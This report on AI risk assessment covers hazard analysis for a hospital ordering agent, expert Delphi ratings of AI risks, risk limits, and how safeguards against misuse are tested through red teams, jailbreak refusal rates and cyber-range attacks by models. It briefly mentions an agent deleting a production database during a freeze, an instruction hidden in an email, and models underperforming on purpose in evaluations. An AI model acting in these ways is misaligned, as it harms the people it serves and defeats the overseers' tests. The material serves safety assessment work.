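The MIT list is a good place to start, and Slattery and colleagues recommend using its 24 subdomains as a checklist. The team assessing the hospital agent would ask how each one could apply on the wards. For "unequal performance across groups", they might ask whether the agent makes more errors with children's doses. For "overreliance", they might ask whether the pharmacist has stopped reading the drafts. The team can cross out "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" for an agent that only drafts medicine orders, provided they write down why. The company has to keep that entry for the model on the internet, where users can write and run programs.

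A general list of harms misses hazards specific to a particular setting. Slattery and colleagues left out frameworks that deal with only one sector, so their list covers little of hospital medicine, and no general list includes a wholesaler's daily ordering deadline. To find these hazards, Mylius proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method already common in aviation, railways and the car industry. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA is based on the observation that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken part. For example, an agent may be waiting for a pharmacist to confirm a dose while the pharmacist waits for the agent's draft, so the patient gets no medicine even though both are working properly.

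The method has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as the death of a patient.
2. Map who controls what: which person or program gives which commands, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is wrong, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each of these failures.

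During the third step the analyst ignores both causes and existing safeguards. If a team leaves a hazard off the list because "the pharmacist would catch that," nobody will remember it when the hospital drops the approval step. The analysis does not have to be a huge project. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked on one part-time for five months. Finding the same defects at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

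In everyday words, the team asks of each function what happens if it is absent, wrong, late or excessive. For an agent that orders goods, "excessive" has to cover quantity as well as duration. Here are the answers for three functions of the hospital agent, all invented:

| Function | Absent | Wrong | Late | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare stock with need | A ward runs out of adrenaline without warning | The agent counts expired ampoules as usable | The agent works from Friday's stock count on Monday | The agent counts the same need on every check and drafts a new order each time |
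| Draft the order | A newly prescribed drug never appears in any draft | The draft names morphine at ten times the right strength | The draft misses the wholesaler's daily deadline | The draft asks for ten weeks' supply, and other hospitals go short |
| Pass the draft to a pharmacist | An urgent draft stays in the system unseen | The summary on the screen differs from the actual order | Routine drafts arrive ahead of an urgent one | So many drafts arrive that pharmacists approve them unread |

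Some of these entries become clearer with arithmetic. If five pharmacists share the 2,000 daily drafts over an eight-hour shift, each has 400 to check, or one every 72 seconds without a break. Other entries require knowledge of the wards. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may decide badly. If a doctor tells a nurse to halve a dose but doesn't update the record until that evening, the agent will compare the stock with the old dose until then.

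Asking the same questions would have revealed the hazard in the Replit case. For the function "change the database", "wrong timing" would mean a change during a freeze, and "excessive" would mean deleting everything. This is easy to see in hindsight, but answering the questions doesn't require guessing the agent's motives.

They also uncover hazards in the software around a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to tools that use a language model to carry out safety analysis. It lists hazards that a better model would not remove, such as unlogged calls to the model, governing instructions that change between runs, and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

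Each answer then goes into a hazard log, a running record of every known hazard and what people are doing about it. Three entries might look like this:

| Hazard | Who could come to harm | Possible causes | Safeguards now | Responsible person and next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Draft names morphine at ten times the right strength | Patients on the ward | Similar product names; a tampered catalogue | Pharmacist's approval | Chief pharmacist: measure how often pharmacists catch it |
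| H2. Agent works from an outdated dose | The patient whose dose changed | A change passed on by word of mouth; a delayed update | None | Head nurse: count late updates for a month |
| H3. Draft asks for ten weeks' supply | Patients in other hospitals | Confusion of boxes with tablets; an instruction hidden in an email; a misaligned agent | Pharmacist's approval | Purchasing manager: set a maximum quantity for each drug |

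The classifications are useful again when the team fills in the column of causes. A system can order far too much because of a mistake, an attack or misalignment, and going through the four DeepMind areas for each hazard helps the team think of all the possible causes. The overlap between areas doesn't matter, because the log has room for several causes. Numbering the entries lets the team trace each later test or safeguard back to the hazard it addresses. The columns for probability and severity stay empty until the team ranks the hazards.

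The company cannot fill in such a table for everything that three million people do with its model, but it can for the functions it controls, such as refusing dangerous requests. If the model doesn't refuse when it should, it helps a poisoner. If it refuses the wrong request, it turns away a nurse who asks about an overdose. If it refuses too late, it has already given half the instructions. If it refuses too broadly, users get no medical answers at all.

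### Signs of an incomplete list

No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but some signs suggest that it isn't. One is an empty cell in the table of functions with no written explanation of why nothing can go wrong there. Another is that every hazard already has a safeguard, which probably means the team listed what its safeguards prevent when it should have started from the harm.

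The entries may also be too similar. If all of them concern the model's answers, the team has probably forgotten permissions, suppliers and tired staff. If users are the only people listed as at risk, it has forgotten bystanders such as the patients of other hospitals. Teams also often overlook the period before release. In the MIT collection, 62% of the risks arise after release and only 13% before it, though Slattery and colleagues caution that nobody knows what the right proportion would be. Still, a company should look again if its log contains nothing about, for example, theft of the weights during training.

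The team can test the log more directly by checking whether it contains equivalents of past incidents, such as the Replit deletion, from a public database. There are many to choose from. Qiao and colleagues report that an OECD monitor recorded about 4,600 incidents and hazards from media reports in 2025, up from about 2,700 in 2024, though part of that rise may reflect more reporting. If an unlisted incident occurs on the hospital's own wards, the team should add it to the log and ask which question would have revealed it.

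Finally, two teams can make separate lists and compare them to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The method assumes that the teams' findings are independent, but two groups of engineers with the same training will tend to overlook the same hazards. This makes their lists overlap more, so the estimate comes out too low. A second team of nurses and wholesalers' staff would be a better check than more engineers.

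## Ranking the harms and deciding how much risk is acceptable

The hospital's hazard log lists the hazards, but its probability and severity columns are still empty. The team needs both values to decide which hazards to work on first and when a hazard's risk is low enough to accept.

### Expected harm and where it misleads

Assessors usually start by ranking hazards by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A hazard with a 50% chance of killing 200 people and one with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 both have an expected harm of 100 deaths, but few assessors would treat them alike.

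A 50% chance of a disaster that kills 200 people and a 1% chance of one that kills 10,000 both have an expected harm of 100 deaths. But a city's emergency services can cope with the smaller disaster, while the larger one would overwhelm them, and some of the injured would die for lack of care. The two estimates can also be wrong by very different amounts. The true probability can be at most double the 50% estimate, but a 1% estimate usually rests on little data, and if the true figure is 10%, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths. A rare disaster may also happen without a smaller accident to warn people first, so they have to prevent it without relying on such a warning.

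Multiplying probability by severity stops working for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite. Every hazard that could lead to extinction would then rank equally at the top, and a safeguard could improve a hazard's score only by reducing its probability to zero. It is safer to keep probability and severity in separate columns and to use the product only to compare hazards of similar size, such as two kinds of mix-up between headache tablets.

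### What 272 experts believed

For most AI risks nobody has good figures for either column, so researchers have turned to expert judgement. The largest such study to compare individual AI risks is by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Sharing reasons clears up disagreements that come from misreading a definition, and anonymity keeps famous participants from swaying the rest. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025.

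The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT list, each person rating only those they knew about. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

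| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
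| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These are the five with the highest average severity:

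| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

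The intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not measure how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. The intervals also overlap so much that the order within the table means little.

With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The last three are systemic effects.

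Misalignment is not among the five risks the experts rated most severe. They gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, roughly the same as competitive dynamics, and a 9% chance with mitigations. Lack of reliability and security weaknesses are also outside the top five, and the experts put each at between 5% and 10% with mitigations. When all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that worried them most, misalignment, lack of reliability and security weaknesses were not among the five most common choices. The most common was weapons and cyberattacks, which 27% of the experts picked.

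This is only weak evidence that misalignment matters less than misuse, because the category of dangerous capabilities includes harm that misaligned systems cause with those capabilities. An expert who feared that a misaligned system would carry out a devastating cyberattack could have assigned the points to that category.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them, but there is no such record for checking the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

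The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. Only nine participants worked for a frontier AI company. People could nominate themselves, which tends to attract worried people, and participants rated the risks they had chosen to study. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, did. Forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The Delphi team found its results consistent with forecasting platforms "within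 an order of magnitude", but by that standard the true figure could still be 2% where the experts said 20%.

The severity scale also affects the results. It counts either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, which values a life at $100,000. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking only of financial losses. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the team raised it after a trial run because some risks were already causing larger losses each year and would have counted as catastrophes already under way. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss belongs to no level.

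Another difficulty is that the question was ambiguous. According to MIT FutureTech, experts were asked how likely each level of harm was. Over five years, AI-enabled fraud will surely cause both minor and large losses, so the likelihoods need not add up to 100. Experts had to decide for themselves whether to rate the typical case, the worst case or the total.

Average severity can also hide the worst outcomes, because it treats each step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 1,000 people (level 4), and another has an even chance of killing 50 (level 3) or 2 million (level 5). Both average level 4, but the expected deaths are 1,000 for the first and about a million for the second. False information could rank above misalignment for this reason, even though its chance of catastrophe is lower (13% compared with 17%).

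The risks also can't be combined into one total. Saeri and colleagues never asked about the combined probability, and they rule out calculating it as if the risks were independent, which would turn 18 risks of 10% each into about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, a single engineered pandemic could count under several headings.

Given these limitations, the study shows only that a large group of specialists took many different AI risks seriously and did not single out misalignment. They did so before the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of 2026. The study does not show where more funding would do the most good, because the experts did not rate how easy each risk would be to reduce. Their estimate for competitive dynamics was 10 percentage points lower when they assumed mitigations, but this may only be because a high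 estimate has more room to fall. Each expert also had to imagine what the mitigations were.

### Which harms should come first?

Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks for different reasons. Shah and colleagues point out that ordinary engineering practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect these practices to work about as well on AI. They make no such claim about structural risks, which are a much bigger category. But each structural risk may need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a developer is poorly placed to create.

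They also argue that developers must prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of a dangerous ability. But the plan postpones dealing with the most speculative dangers, such as new risks from superintelligence.

The World Internet Conference report has a rule that starts from the situation instead of the type of risk. Qiao and colleagues judge urgency by how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. They judge the potential consequences by how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Each combination calls for a different response:

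| | Local, easier to correct | Widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Contain it quickly: report it, warn people, help those affected | Test before release; keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine quality checks and periodic review | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Voice-cloning scams would go in the upper left box, and the slow effects of AI on young people's employment would go in the lower right. The same type of risk can appear in several boxes, and a hazard can move from one box to another as the technology spreads.

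Three of the five risks still above 10% with mitigations in the Delphi results are structural, and the experts held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks. Someone could cite both findings against DeepMind, which could answer that an AI company's safety team cannot fix unemployment. Saeri and colleagues largely agree, since they assign such problems to competition policy, labour protections and governments. But they add that companies under competitive pressure may lobby those governments for weaker rules. DeepMind's division of labour is therefore reasonable only if others actually address the structural risks.

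The argument about mistakes is weaker. People mostly make mistakes separately, but copies of one model can make the same mistake in thousands of places at once. Qiao and colleagues cite the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which found that a few suppliers dominate the generative AI supply chain, so one disruption could hit many institutions at the same time. DeepMind could reply that its plan lists precautions against mistakes, including gradual release, automatic checks on an AI system's actions and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Keeping AI out of those situations depends on customers as well as developers.

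DeepMind and the World Internet Conference both want tests before release when the harm would be severe and irreversible, so they disagree less than their lists suggest. They differ over smaller, frequent harms, which the conference report puts among the most pressing and DeepMind leaves out of this plan. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, a question that applies to any cut-off based on severity. A flaw that causes a small accident today may cause a large one when the model has more permissions.

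The conference report's rule sets no numerical thresholds, so two assessors can put the same hazard in different boxes. Its supporters could fairly answer that numbers like the Delphi percentages only look more exact. The rule also puts reach and reversibility on one axis, which is a harder problem for the hospital. A fatal overdose is local but irreversible, so containing it quickly, as the rule prescribes, comes too late for the patient. It makes sense for a hospital to place any death on the right-hand side.

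### Ways to set a limit

After ranking the harms, assessors still have to decide when each risk is low enough to accept. One way is to set a maximum frequency for a given harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long used a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as a rough limit on the risk an industry may impose on a member of the public.

Targets work best where failures are common enough to count. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years, or about 2% a year, would be "intolerable" under many established frameworks, and they cite American guidelines for dams. MIT Sloan's summary of the study describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The comparison needs care because dam engineers have records of floods and failures, while the Delphi study relied on expert opinion. Even if the experts' figures were ten times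 too high, a 1% chance of a million deaths would still be very hard to accept.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which don't require an estimate of how often a catastrophe will happen. As Shah and colleagues describe the method, a developer first works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model and which ability they would need. It then chooses a test score that indicates this ability. If a model scores lower, the developer can argue that the model can't cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. The developer also forecasts when a future model will reach the threshold, so that the safeguards are ready in time.

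For the model on the internet, the company might set its threshold at breaking into 5 of 10 practice networks without human help, and start preparing at 3 (both figures are invented). A capability threshold like this can trigger action, but it cannot by itself establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, because it doesn't measure how many criminals will try to use the model, how often the safeguards will fail or how much damage would follow. A model well below the threshold could still help with thousands of small frauds.

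Feakins and colleagues compare these thresholds with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for cars and industrial equipment. In those fields, engineers first assess the risk and then work out how much a safeguard has to reduce it. The levels are usually based on industry standards, while AI developers set their own thresholds under voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues would like equivalent standards for AI, but acknowledge that engineers have had reservations about integrity levels for years.

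British safety regulation is based on a third idea, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The risk owner keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A safeguard that costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth is therefore still required. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity, since the owner looks at what the next safeguard would achieve. But the problem remains if extinction counts as infinitely bad, because even a tiny reduction in its probability would then justify any cost, and the owner could never stop adding safeguards. ALARP also sets no maximum level of risk. Some activities are too dangerous even with every practicable safeguard, so ALARP works best together with a numerical target.

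Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to decide together how much residual risk to tolerate. The experts in the Delphi study considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing them. These results support involving more than the developer, since a company that sets its own limit is largely deciding how much risk other people will bear.

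### A limit for the hospital agent

Hazard H1 in the log is a draft order for morphine at ten times the right strength. The team widens it to all drugs that can kill if ordered at the wrong strength. All the figures that follow are invented.

Of the agent's 73 wrong-strength drafts a year, 6 involve such drugs. Pharmacists miss 5 in 100, so 0.3 dangerous orders a year reach a ward, or about one every three years. Before the hospital group had the agent, staff ordered by hand, and two such orders reached a ward in 20 years. The group decides that the agent must do no worse, so it sets the limit at one every ten years, or 0.1 a year. The agent's current rate is three times that limit. Two cases are little evidence for setting a limit, but patients would have good reason to object to a looser one.

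Engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce it. The group could eliminate this one by no longer letting the agent handle these drugs, but then staff would order them by hand again, and the old rate of 0.1 a year would return. The team therefore compares two additional safeguards. One is a simple program that blocks any strength not on a fixed list for each ward, which catches 9 of every 10 dangerous drafts. The other is a second pharmacist who checks orders for these drugs, which would cut the share that gets through from 5% to 1%.

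| Safeguards | Dangerous orders reaching a ward | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's approval | 0.3 a year (one in about 3 years) | None |
| Approval and list | 0.03 a year (one in about 33 years) | $5,000 |
| Approval, list and second pharmacist | 0.006 a year (one in about 167 years) | A further $60,000 |

The list brings the agent's risk below the limit, but under ALARP the group must still consider the second pharmacist. If one in ten dangerous orders that reach a ward kills a patient, the list costs about $185,000 for each death it prevents, and the second pharmacist costs about $25 million. Spending the second pharmacist's $60,000 elsewhere in the hospitals would probably save more lives, so the group can reasonably decide that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The medical director, as risk owner, signs the decision and records the reasons in the log.

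The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that pharmacists will still catch 95% of the wrong orders that get past the list, because those orders will look more plausible than the ones the list blocks. If pharmacists miss one in six of them, 0.1 dangerous orders a year will reach the wards, which is exactly the limit. That is one order in ten years, too rare to count, so the team has to measure how well each safeguard works. Both safeguards also have to stay in place. Without the pharmacist's approval, 0.6 dangerous orders a year would reach the wards even with the list, which is six times the limit.

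## Assessing deliberate misuse

The wrong-strength drafts in the hospital example occur at about the same rate whether or not anyone looks for them, but people who misuse an AI system respond to what its owner does. When a company blocks a request, some look for a way around the block and others give up. An assessor therefore has to estimate both what attackers could achieve and how long they will keep trying.

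The assessor starts by describing who might attack and how harm would follow. The assessor then tests whether the model has the abilities these attackers lack, compares what people can do with and without the model, tests the safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. The results can support one of two arguments. In an inability argument, the assessor claims that the model could not give an attacker enough help even with every safeguard switched off. In a safeguards argument, the assessor accepts that the model could help but claims that getting the help takes more effort than attackers will put in.

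### Who might attack, and how

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to assist serious cyberattacks. They describe each danger as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. They rank attackers in seven tiers, from a disgruntled worker with no technical skills to a state that spends up to $1 billion on one operation. Their main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security and has several weeks and at most $1,000. The next tier up is an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. They count it as uplift if the model lets someone perform at a higher tier.

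Nobody can test every combination, so the template starts with the easiest attacks that would still do unacceptable harm. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

A misuse assessment depends heavily on the attacker the assessor has in mind. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, also consider an unskilled person acting alone, but assume a budget of almost $30,000. A safeguard that costs $5,000 to get around would stop the data analyst but not this attacker.

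For the model on the internet, the company might consider a person with no hacking experience who wants to shut down a water supplier's computers. The hospital group has more to fear from its own staff. A nurse who steals opioids could overstate the ward's use so that the agent orders more. The nurse could have done the same on a paper form, so the hospital group needs to assess whether the agent makes the theft easier. It might if the person who used to fill in the orders would have wondered why the ward's morphine use had doubled.

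### From a claim of inability down to the evidence

One line of the template's argument runs like this, in simplified form:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses none through conventional attacks, meaning kinds of attack that people already use.
3. It can't raise a technical non-expert to an apprentice's level at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
4. It can't do so on a chosen set of practice tasks in finding weaknesses.
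5. In a specific test of those tasks, it scored below the apprentice's level.

An outsider can check the fifth claim against the test records. Each of the other claims depends on the narrower claim below it and on a reason to think that the narrower claim is a fair substitute for the broader one. Goemans and colleagues attach the known objections, which they call defeaters, to these steps.

The second claim leaves out kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet. The template covers these by having the developer watch for them after release and withdraw the model if necessary. The defeater is that a developer has strong reasons to keep a profitable product on the market.

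The fourth claim relies on proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real crime. In a typical task, the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Such tasks are easy to grade, but a good score matters only if it predicts success against a real water supplier. Ideally, the developer would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks and set the pass mark from their results. Even then, paid volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. Because the company wants to release the model, evaluators may also be tempted to choose tasks it fails.

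A model may also score low in the fifth claim only because the testers did not bring out its full capability. Attackers can give it better instructions and extra tools, or train it further. Under the template, testers should match the effort of the attacker they have described, so an argument about a data analyst requires less effort than one about a foreign intelligence service. A model might also underperform on purpose, which belongs in the assessment of misalignment.

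### Why inability arguments are expiring

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template in 2024, developers relied mostly on inability arguments. In cybersecurity, the best models have since outgrown them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and according to The Decoder, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

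AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates a well-defended research company, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI gave the models the goal of taking control of the research network's Windows systems and no further help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

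Zorz (2026) lists the caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection software, but no human or AI defender responded to the attack, and one of Windows' security features was off. The network was small and, unusually for today, did not use cloud services. The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so the runs don't show that either model could have got in from outside. But a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved the results.

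AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and its target was not critical infrastructure. But the third claim in the template would be very hard to defend for either model. A person who only has to supply a goal doesn't need an apprentice's skills, and the data analyst's $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra if the model's safeguards were off.

OpenAI's rules lead to a similar conclusion. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. While GPT-6.2 Astra was in testing, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened the safeguards. An inability argument can fail this way before anyone has proved that the model is capable, because the developer must show that it isn't. Constantin reports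 that OpenAI rated Astra Critical at launch and that AISI's results support the rating.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. A developer could still make an inability argument about the most difficult attacks, although easier attacks can also do a lot of damage.

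New tests also go out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of this length's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Zero Energy took five months to build, which at the faster rate is long enough for the length to double.

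The same figures show that a test can easily stop too early. The February estimate allowed each model 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so that limit would have ended it about 3% of the way through. AISI has found that raising such limits changes measured ability. Making too few attempts can also mislead. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, as Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, an evaluator who runs it only twice has a 49% chance of seeing only failures.

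In the invented example, the company set its threshold at breaking into 5 of 10 practice networks. Suppose the last version of its model broke into 2, and the new one breaks into 6. The company can no longer argue that the model is unable to help attackers, so it has to find out how much the model adds to what they can already do and how well the safeguards work.

### Measuring uplift

A model may contain dangerous information that any attacker could find with a search engine. To measure uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker, researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare their performance, as in a drug trial. Two such trials in biology appeared in February 2026 and had very different results.

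*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week study in a real laboratory. 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a technique for producing viruses from their genetic code. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

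Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

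*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on computer-based work instead. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific or technical background did longer programming tasks, usually one each. With AI models, the novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often scored higher on their own, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

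A model can greatly improve a novice's answers on a computer-based proxy task without making a measurable difference in the laboratory, where success also depends on manual skill and practice. Someone who relied only on the computer-based trial could easily overestimate the danger.

The laboratory trial doesn't prove safety either. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. The volunteers had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend a year. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, which most lone attackers would lack. A company with a new model would need to repeat the trial, ideally with more people and with tasks that more of them can finish.

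### Testing the safeguards

Developers often report the share of attacks that their safeguards stop. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's testing, Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may get the account banned. The percentage alone doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to succeed.

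Clymer and colleagues measure the difficulty of misuse directly, by the time it takes. Their hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, screens requests and answers with separate programs, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks, and fixes known weaknesses every 24 hours.

To test safeguards against misuse, experts write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered, and keep it secret from the people who build the safeguards. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each tester showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

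Constant bans would interrupt this test, so the developer simulates them by telling testers when it would have banned them and adding a time penalty. A second team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account.

These tests are useful only if the testers try at least as hard as attackers would. A tester who owns shares in the company may not want to delay a release, and a bored one may stop looking. Clymer and colleagues therefore pay testers for getting past the safeguards, hire outsiders with no stake in the company, and drop testers who do much worse than the rest. Testers may use anything a real attacker could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets, and may start with whichever requests they find easiest.

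The company should also measure how often its safeguards block legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals have faced high refusal rates. OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders a more permissive model. That helps them, but the vetting is then itself a safeguard that needs testing.

### Turning effort into risk

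Suppose testers need two weeks to get ten answers. Whether that is enough depends on how patient attackers are and how much the answers help them. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in what they call an uplift model. The expected damage in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage if one succeeds. The function p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers are willing to work that long. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R once for a world without its model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

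The safeguards enter through p(t), because they slow attackers down. If an attacker needs r answers and could use Q of them a week, the work would take r/Q weeks without safeguards. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) weeks, where E(r) is the extra time that the red team needed. The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

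Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work, but leave experts on each threat to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. The following figures for the attack on a water supplier are invented. Attackers make 20 attempts a year, and each success does $50 million of damage. They can use 10 answers a week, and the safeguards add two weeks for every 10 answers. An attacker who needs 40 answers would therefore take 4 weeks without safeguards and 12 weeks with them. One who gives up after 12 weeks gets only as far as they would have in 4 weeks without safeguards.

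| Attacker gives up after | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | With the model, no safeguards | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 6 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 36 weeks | 2 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| **Expected damage a year** | | $8 million | $72 million | $16 million |

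The model would add $64 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $8 million with them. If the company has set its limit at $10 million, it can release the model with the safeguards.

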